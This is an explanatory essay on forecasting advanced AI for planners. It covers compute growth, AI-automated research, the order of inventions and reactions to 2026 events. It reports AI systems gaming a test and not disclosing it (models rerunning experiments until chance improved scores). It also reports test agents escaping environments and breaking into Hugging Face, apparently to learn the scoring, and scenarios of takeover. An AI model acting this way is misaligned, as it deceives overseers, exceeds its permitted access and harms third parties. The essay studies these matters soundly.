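Any figure such as 10^34 FLOP holds only for a particular set of algorithms. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper also collects estimates for more advanced models, which range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, to tenfold a year for all stages together. The range is wide partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much computing went into most models released since 2024.

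Developers also need chips to run models after training. Since about 2024, they have improved results by letting a trained model work longer on each problem. An accounting firm might get reliable accounts from an existing model by paying for it to check its work several times. The Decoder reports that the share of OpenAI's computing used to run models on its own coding work grew 100-fold in six months.

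Companies also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A planner who watches only the largest training run will therefore miss much of what determines progress.

### How long growth can continue

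The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly half an order of magnitude. If training runs grow at the same pace and better algorithms add a further 2.5-fold to tenfold gain each year, effective compute grows by 0.9 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. If two estimates of the compute required differ by six orders of magnitude, effective compute would then reach the higher one four to six and a half years after the lower one.

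Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could hold this back. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run and multiplies that by 2.5 every year would be spending about $9.5 trillion after ten years, close to a third of what the American economy now produces annually. If computing power grows more slowly, algorithmic progress might slow too, because researchers have historically made it while computing power was growing. But more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

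Slower growth in effective compute makes disagreement about the requirement matter more. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years and by 0.4 orders a year after that. Developers would reach a requirement four orders above the starting level in four years, but a requirement ten orders above it would take them 19 years, because the last six orders would take 15. If growth had stayed at one order a year, the two dates would be only six years apart.

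### When AI speeds up its own development

So far, people have done the research that makes effective compute grow. Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023, drops that assumption. He divides the economy's cognitive work into tasks, and AI becomes able to do more of them as effective compute rises. Takeoff in his model is the period between AI that could do 20 per cent of this work and AI that could do all of it. It proceeds in a loop:

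1. Developers train a system with more effective compute, and it can do a larger share of tasks.
2. Companies put it to work, output rises, and investors pay for more chips.
3. The system also takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster.
4. Effective compute grows more quickly, and the next system arrives sooner.

According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. To see why, suppose three orders of magnitude remain and effective compute grows by one order a year, half from chips and half from algorithms. The wait is three years. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, growth rises to 1.5 orders a year and the wait falls to two years.

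Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product of three responses is greater than one: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI's capabilities, and how strongly those capabilities respond to better algorithms. If the responses were 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, their product would be 0.84, so the acceleration would fade.

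Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the real figure. Each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, but engineers' reports suggest the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues made this calculation in September 2026, before METR published its findings on faster progress at Anthropic, and they already thought the return was rising.

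A loop can also stall after a promising start. If two steps of a training method each use half the computing power, AI that eliminates the computing needed for one step only halves the total. AI's progress might also speed up only on work that a computer can check, such as tuning algorithms, and stay slow on everything else. An AI company's research could then speed up dramatically while the college's graduates noticed little change.

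### Two tests of automated research

How far AI can take over research is therefore one of the most important unknowns in any AI scenario. Two tests published in October 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments for a given problem. On eight AI research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. A model that reaches an expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

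Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so models were mainly reaching good results sooner.

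*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that covered a whole research project. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. After an adjustment for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and neither disclosed this properly. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its result.

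These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and a quick, reliable score, whereas Owen and Bye wanted a new idea. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours may be too short to invent one.

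Epoch AI set a very demanding standard by comparing the models with one successful published method. The comparison does not include human projects that failed to produce anything comparable. Epoch AI also tested only one problem, and the models that had not seen the paper were older than Opus 5.5.

Other studies also find that AI agents do better on problems with good benchmarks than on open-ended questions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that agents found better training methods for ten well-benchmarked safety problems, such as deception, than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Agents did much worse on two open-ended questions from unpublished papers, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed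 the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising directions based on poor data and stopped with over half their budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

Models are also weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

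A planner could build opposite scenarios from these results, depending on whether AI progress needs new ideas or can continue for years by making better use of existing ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models will get better at choosing problems as quickly as they get better at choosing experiments, which nobody has shown.

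The earlier example had three orders of magnitude to go, with growth split evenly between chips and algorithms. A planner who trusts the extrapolation might suppose that AI makes algorithmic progress four times as fast. Effective compute would then grow by 2.5 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait would be about 14 months. A planner who gives more weight to Epoch AI's result might suppose that AI soon exhausts the known methods and algorithmic progress falls by half. Effective compute would then grow by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait would be four years.

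If the college starts its building now, the building will open in 2029, after the change in the first scenario but before it in the second. Epoch AI plans to expand its test and repeat it on new models. If a new model matches a human invention it was never shown, the slower scenario will lose much of its support.

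## Which inventions will arrive first, and why does the order matter?

Forecasts of computing power suggest how soon AI will become more capable in general, but a college that trains bookkeepers also needs to know which abilities will come first. If AI can keep accounts several years before it can audit them, the college can move its students into auditing. If both abilities arrive together, that plan fails, even if the forecast of general capability was right.

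Tech-tree uncertainty is uncertainty about the order in which inventions will arrive. A tech tree shows possible inventions and which ones make others possible. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces the idea to the 1980 board game Civilization and Sid Meier's 1991 computer game, in which players cannot build some things until they have discovered others. The article describes a map of more than 1,550 real technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with more than 1,700 links between them. The map's maker warns that nobody can extend it forward to find the next big technology.

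### Possibility, route and timing

Sometimes planners do not know whether an invention is possible. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of unreleased models had independently led each company to mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. The weaknesses had existed from the start, so an attack had always been possible, but a planner who left it out of a scenario in 2025 could not have known that.

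In other cases, people expect a result but do not know how someone will reach it. In November 2026 there were two attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with Claude on a proof that a computer could check. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of about 900 pages without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If Masullo had finished first, mathematicians would have gained only the theorem. Alpöge's proof also gave them evidence that an AI system can help prove other theorems as hard as this one.

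The effects of an invention also depend on what else exists when it arrives. The American standards body NIST had already published new encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect them. If researchers had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no such standards to switch to. But the standards protect only systems that have adopted them. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several more years to switch their systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

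### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some of this uncertainty could never be removed. His targets were "historicists" such as Marx, who claimed to have found laws that govern the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

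1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Anyone who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

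Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it yet, so a correct prediction never qualifies. This definition doesn't settle how much of what will matter later is unknown now. The article mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences* goes further and defends the possibility that a scientific community could predict its own original work.

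The Riemann hypothesis helps show the limits of Popper's argument. Mathematicians had believed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so they could say what a proof would establish. Popper was right that they could not describe the proof itself without having found it. People could still forecast its date, but they did so badly. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters still expected one in 2035 a week before Alpöge announced his.

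Popper's argument is therefore strongest against detailed predictions of how an invention will come about, because someone who knows every step to an invention has nearly invented it. It is much weaker against predictions in outline. It also allows conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will follow", which Popper considered typical of natural science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, which is not true of society. A scenario consists largely of conditional statements. For example, a planner can work out what follows if attackers learn to break a bank's encryption before the bank replaces it, without knowing how or when they will learn.

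Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change. METR's doubling time for software tasks is a trend in this sense. Planners can use it, but they also need to ask what sustains it.

### How strategists drew the tree in 2012 and 2014

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, drew a probability tree. Its first fork has five branches, depending on which event happens first. He assigned illustrative probabilities of 52 per cent to "unfriendly" AI, whose goals conflict with human welfare, 35 per cent to human extinction from other causes, 7 per cent to whole brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software), and 1 per cent to "friendly" AI. The remaining 5 per cent covered everything else.

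Muehlhauser planned to add more forks, including one in which a private group that cared about safety spent at least $30 billion on brain emulation. The group might succeed before any government, then copy safety researchers into software so that they could design friendly AI. He also warned that such trees quickly become too large to handle. A reader raised the deeper problem that the branches did not match the work engineers would do. The insight that makes an AI safe might be visible only to someone examining a system that was already close to working.

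Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described five routes to intelligence far beyond today's human level: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom thought emulation could not arrive soon, because it depended on several technologies that did not yet exist. He was less sure that there would be advance warning of AI. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone would soon find the right insight and program the beginnings of a superintelligence on an ordinary personal computer.

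Companies trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, in data centres that cost billions, and sold each version to the public. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both had a branch for AI, the leading technology, but their trees left out the intermediate period. As of 2026, none of Muehlhauser's five events has happened, yet AI already writes software, proves theorems and finds flaws in encryption. A planner who used his tree in 2012 would have had no branch for this situation.

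A mathematician and a commercial model proved the Riemann hypothesis before any AI had the power to rebuild planets. Bostrom had used the same problem in a thought experiment, in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to help with the task. He wanted to show how a harmless request could end in disaster, not forecast how the proof would come. But anyone who pictured the future that way would have expected the same machine to produce the proof and have the power to rebuild planets.

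### Three paths to AGI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares routes by what changes before AGI arrives. Its paper *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three hypothetical paths. Two of them refer to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that it soon far surpasses people.

| Path | What happens before AGI | What deserves priority |
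|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off the explosion | Preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents take on larger tasks in many industries, some people become very rich and many lose their jobs | Legal and technical rules for AI agents, a balance of power among people, and governments that can keep up |
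| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Ways to measure which tools are trustworthy, and groundwork for ambitious cooperation |

The same project can be valuable on one path and nearly useless on another. On the silent path, Forethought would postpone most preparation for other changes, because superintelligent AI could do that work. On the epistemics path, it would give less priority to plans that assume institutions will keep making decisions as they do now.

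Forethought thinks too many people plan only for AGI, which means preparing only for the silent path. It considers two reasons for doing so: progress might be too fast for any other change to spread first, and a small group might have the most influence on the silent path, where few others are paying attention. Forethought replies that current systems already seem close to what several transformations that could come before AGI would require, and that technology rarely advances in one large jump. It also sees opportunities for influence on the other paths. Its view of which order is likely is tentative, and it is more confident that the order matters.

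The paths can also overlap, so a planner who had to assign 2026 to one row of the table would miss part of what happened. METR found that progress at Anthropic has accelerated, mostly because of AI, which resembles the beginning of an intelligence explosion. But it was not silent, because the same company's model was also in the news for its work in mathematics.

Forethought suggests judging which change will come first by asking what each one requires technically, who is paying for it, how quickly people would adopt it, whether it depends on another change and whether anyone is deliberately promoting it. By these criteria, tools for attacking computers seem likely to arrive before tools that help governments cooperate. Software can check whether an attack worked, and an attacker can use the tool alone, whereas a tool for negotiating treaties is of little use until several governments trust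 it.

### Six orders of three inventions

Suppose that three things are still to come: automated AI research, strong cyberattack tools, and AI tools that help governments negotiate agreements and check compliance. Governments might want to agree on a slowdown before AI takes over AI research and the pace increases. Whether they have time depends on the order, which some invented numbers can illustrate:

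- The inventions arrive in months 0, 6 and 15.
- Governments start negotiating when attack tools or automated research alarm them, whichever happens first.
- An agreement takes 18 months by ordinary methods, but coordination tools double the pace once they exist.

| Order of arrival | Talks begin | Agreement reached | Relative to automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, coordination, research | month 0 | month 12 | 3 months before |
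| Coordination, attack, research | month 6 | month 15 | same month |
| Coordination, research, attack | month 6 | month 15 | 9 months after |
| Attack, research, coordination | month 0 | month 16.5 | 10.5 months after |
| Research, coordination, attack | month 0 | month 12 | 12 months after |
| Research, attack, coordination | month 0 | month 16.5 | 16.5 months after |

In the top row, governments do a third of the work in the first six months. The rest would normally take a year, but the new tools cut that to six months. If coordination tools and automated research swap places, governments miss the deadline by ten and a half months, even though everyone is just as willing to cooperate and the three inventions still arrive within the same 15 months.

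In this example, governments don't use coordination tools until something alarms them, so having the tools first is not enough. If governments began talks in month 0 without waiting for an alarm, they would finish in month 9. That would be six months before automated research arrives if attack tools come second, but three months too late if automated research comes second. An early reason to negotiate can therefore matter as much as better tools.

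The example is too optimistic about the top row in one respect. Attack tools that frighten governments into negotiating could also undermine the agreement they reach. One side could tamper with the computers that monitor compliance, or steal a model from a company that had paused. The bottom rows may be too pessimistic, because automated research would probably bring the remaining inventions sooner. A late agreement could also help if advanced research needed a few very large data centres, which inspectors could find.

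### Uneven arrival in 2026

In 2026 AI did some of the hardest intellectual work while still failing at tasks most people find trivial, even though people tend to assume that a machine will manage easy things before hard ones.

In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI calls the first somewhat famous problem solved by one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster later announced a stronger one. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check every logical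 step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

Even superforecasters misjudged the pace, having given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. In March, Tao had explained that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the quasi-Riemann proof drew on many ideas that people had toyed with but never combined, but the full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

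*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published four days after Alpöge's announcement, contains 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

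Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so the error rates they report are probably higher than in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench (2026)* also finds consistent weaknesses across its 2,876 visual questions, again chosen because people find them easy. But in *FlowBench (2026)*, which tests spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about real scenes, and its lead was largest on questions that involved judging distances. People did better than all the base models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered different sets of questions.

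A planner might conclude that AI will first master work that a computer can check. Yudkowsky's version of this conclusion is more worrying, because he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence involved does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Both views fit what has happened so far, but they imply different orders for future inventions.

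AI may be able to help predict part of the order in which inventions arrive. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve? (2026)*, researchers asked a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to pick 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, 13 of which they later had to drop. The model's probability estimates were badly wrong, but they were useful for ranking the problems by difficulty. Because the model chose the list itself, the study cannot show how well it would rank problems it rated as harder.

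This means the college can't reliably predict when software will take over a bookkeeping task from how hard people find it. AI might apply a complicated tax rule correctly but misread a photograph of a crumpled receipt. If a firm had 1,000 receipts a month and its software read 97 per cent of them correctly, it would still have 30 errors to find. Students who can find them would have work for as long as software keeps making such errors, but nobody has shown how long that will be.

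### Is the order already fixed?

If technologies always developed in the same order, planners would only need to discover that order. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence comes from simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracies. They estimate that enough computing power to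 train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later.

*Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to the essay, gives counterexamples. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Asterisk's map contains a similar case. Water clocks are at least 3,500 years old and glassblowing about 2,000, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass dates from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. An invention can therefore appear more than a thousand years after everything it seems to need is available.

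The events of 2026 give some support to Barnett and colleagues. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, and rival groups were working on Navier–Stokes at the same time. With so many people and so much money in AI, long delays like the hourglass's are less likely. However, simultaneous discovery shows only that inventions tend to follow soon after their prerequisites, not which of two independent inventions will arrive first. Attack tools and coordination tools, for example, both build on capable language models, and either could come first. Drago makes the same point about cyberattack and cyberdefence in general.

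The two sides are also thinking about different lengths of time. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay a technology, but expect them to fail eventually if it offers large and immediate advantages. One of their examples is the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. That supports their claim about the long run, but for a planner who expects the main events of the AI transition to fall within a few years, a five-year delay could change the whole sequence. In the example of the six orders, nine months separated the best row from a much worse one.

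### Can people change it on purpose?

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Forethought suggests investing more in some technologies than in others, and encouraging or slowing their adoption. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous and would try to leave it by developing other uses of AI first, such as tools for coordination. It adds that only people alive before a change can prepare for it, whereas many more people, and AI systems, can work on later problems.

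Drago's main historical example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported when it could not yet compete with fossil fuels. He also cites the Moon landings, which created an early market for integrated circuits. Barnett and colleagues respond to cases like these by arguing that a society can easily choose among energy sources because it has substitutes, but that nobody has found a substitute for nuclear weapons, and countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They also argue that the absence of human cloning is weak evidence that societies can refuse a technology, because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

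Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that anything people decline to build was never decisive. He also points out that Mechanize is recruiting engineers, which would be unnecessary if its success were inevitable. But a company can try to hasten something it expects to happen anyway, so the recruiting does not refute the argument. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects instead that humanity could become better coordinated and then choose its path through the tech tree. If he is right, humanity's past failures to steer technology are a weak guide to whether it can do so in future, and coordination tools would matter for every later invention.

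Even willing governments would find it hard to speed up only the safer technologies, because a better language model can help diplomats draft a treaty and also help thieves write convincing emails. Support may also take too long to work, since renewable energy needed decades of it and transformative AI may arrive sooner. Karl Popper preferred to pursue one specific goal at a time and watch for unintended harm. That approach suits a government funding a particular defence better than one trying to control the order in which all technologies arrive.

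Defenders need to replace vulnerable encryption before attackers learn how to break it. To give them time, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the weaknesses they had found, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Both companies appear to be continuing, and say that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

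Their separate discoveries support that view, but withholding the methods is worthwhile only if it gains time. Both companies expect to finish switching their systems by the middle of 2027, so a seven-month delay would be enough to protect them. A hospital that needs three years to replace its equipment would be protected only if attackers took much longer.

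## How will governments, companies and the public react?

How soon a hospital replaces vulnerable encryption depends on whether a health ministry orders the work and who pays for it. Similarly, the college has no measured trend from which to predict when a tax authority will accept accounts that no human has signed.

### Why reactions are harder to predict than trends

A company deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rivals will do, while they make the same guess about it. Suppose two AI companies would like to slow down together. Compared with both racing, each gains 3 if both slow. If only one slows, it loses 2 and its rival gains 1. If a company thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 2, and racing is worth *q*. It does better by slowing only if *q* is above 0.5.

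The two companies may therefore both slow or both race, depending on what each expects of the other, so a forecaster who knew their preferences perfectly could still get the outcome wrong. A public promise that moves *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 would reverse both decisions without changing what either company wants.

Promises work only if rivals believe them. Anthropic once proposed a pause on condition that leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify it. Researchers at Fudan University read the proposal as part of a corporate strategy that also includes defence work and political advocacy. *Same Song, New Ticker* calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse.

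Companies and governments also keep secrets, and their leaders change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift while calls for restrictions on AI grow. A scenario written in October may need to be revised by January to account for a new Congress, even if the technology develops exactly as expected.

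### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also act on the forecasts and scenarios they read, which can change the events described. This effect, called reflexivity, can make a prediction come true or fail.

Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that helped to fulfil itself. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues recount that the American semiconductor industry then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so companies and investors could plan around the same dates. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry recognised that a company that didn't keep up with the trend would fall behind.

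A warning that people heed makes the outcome it predicts less likely. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that attackers will use AI to shut down a country's hospitals if nobody prepares, and preparation would cut that chance by four fifths. If hospitals prepare with probability *h*, the chance of a shutdown is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8*h*). Suppose also that hospitals are more likely to prepare when the forecast is more alarming, so that *h* equals the published probability *p*. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is the solution to *p* = 0.6(1 − 0.8*p*), or about 41 per cent.

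But if the analysts publish 60 per cent, more hospitals prepare and the chance falls to about 31 per cent, so the less accurate forecast protects more patients. The analysts can avoid choosing between accuracy and protecting patients by publishing a conditional forecast, "60 per cent if nobody prepares", which remains true however hospitals respond.

Forecasts of early AGI can speed development by attracting money and talent, but they can also alarm regulators, who may slow it. Because people react to forecasts, it is also harder to judge afterwards whether the forecasts were right. An author whose predicted disaster never came can always claim that people heeded the warning, so a planner should ask for evidence of what those people did in response.

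### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned of the model's capabilities and responded to them at the same time by withholding the model from the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

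According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

Anyone planning around that announcement would have expected the restriction to last for some time. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its guardrails.

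The two announcements may be easier to reconcile than they look. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards precise enough to separate attackers from defenders. Diverting nearly all security questions is a cruder safeguard that also turns away people trying to fix their own code. But an outsider could hardly have predicted on 2 June that Anthropic would settle for it.

The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic released successors to both on 9 November, so the directive did not keep such models off the market for long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June.

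Mythos also changed what Anthropic wanted from governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company had supported transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He now proposes mandatory testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, governments could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A scenario written in early 2026 would have been out of date by June if it assumed Anthropic's policy position would not change.

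Amodei thought even the governments that had begun to act were at least a year behind the technology. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until they have become hard to manage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents took part, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but reactions continued for months.

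| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | More than 1,100 employees of four AI companies | Asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed |
| By 2 September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Paused some training |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees |
| By mid-October | European Commission | Reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain models |
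| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI |
| 4 December | European Commission | Reportedly planned formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter within hours, and that some people in the industry attributed the training pauses directly to it. California alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported the plan for formal investigations. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such tests from EU law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

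A planner could not have predicted these reactions from the damage alone, because people were responding to what they thought might happen next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow development: the break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. Someone who thought the agents had merely exploited a badly designed test would have had much less reason to act.

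The reactions also came at very different speeds. Companies endorsed a letter within hours, but California took about four months to sue. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon roughly doubles in four months, so by the time a court rules, the agents in use will be much more capable than the ones in the case.

The agents at Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, but Anthropic attracted the Commission's attention after disclosing that its own agents had also escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. If disclosure leads to investigations, some companies may disclose less. Planners could then mistake a fall in reported incidents for a fall in actual incidents.

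### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the trained values a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

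Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants American law to require every leading company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving algorithms while they wait to start the large training run, so most of the six weeks is not lost.

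The waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies applied them to every new model throughout the takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The other figures are Lifland's medians.

| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
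|---|---|---|---|
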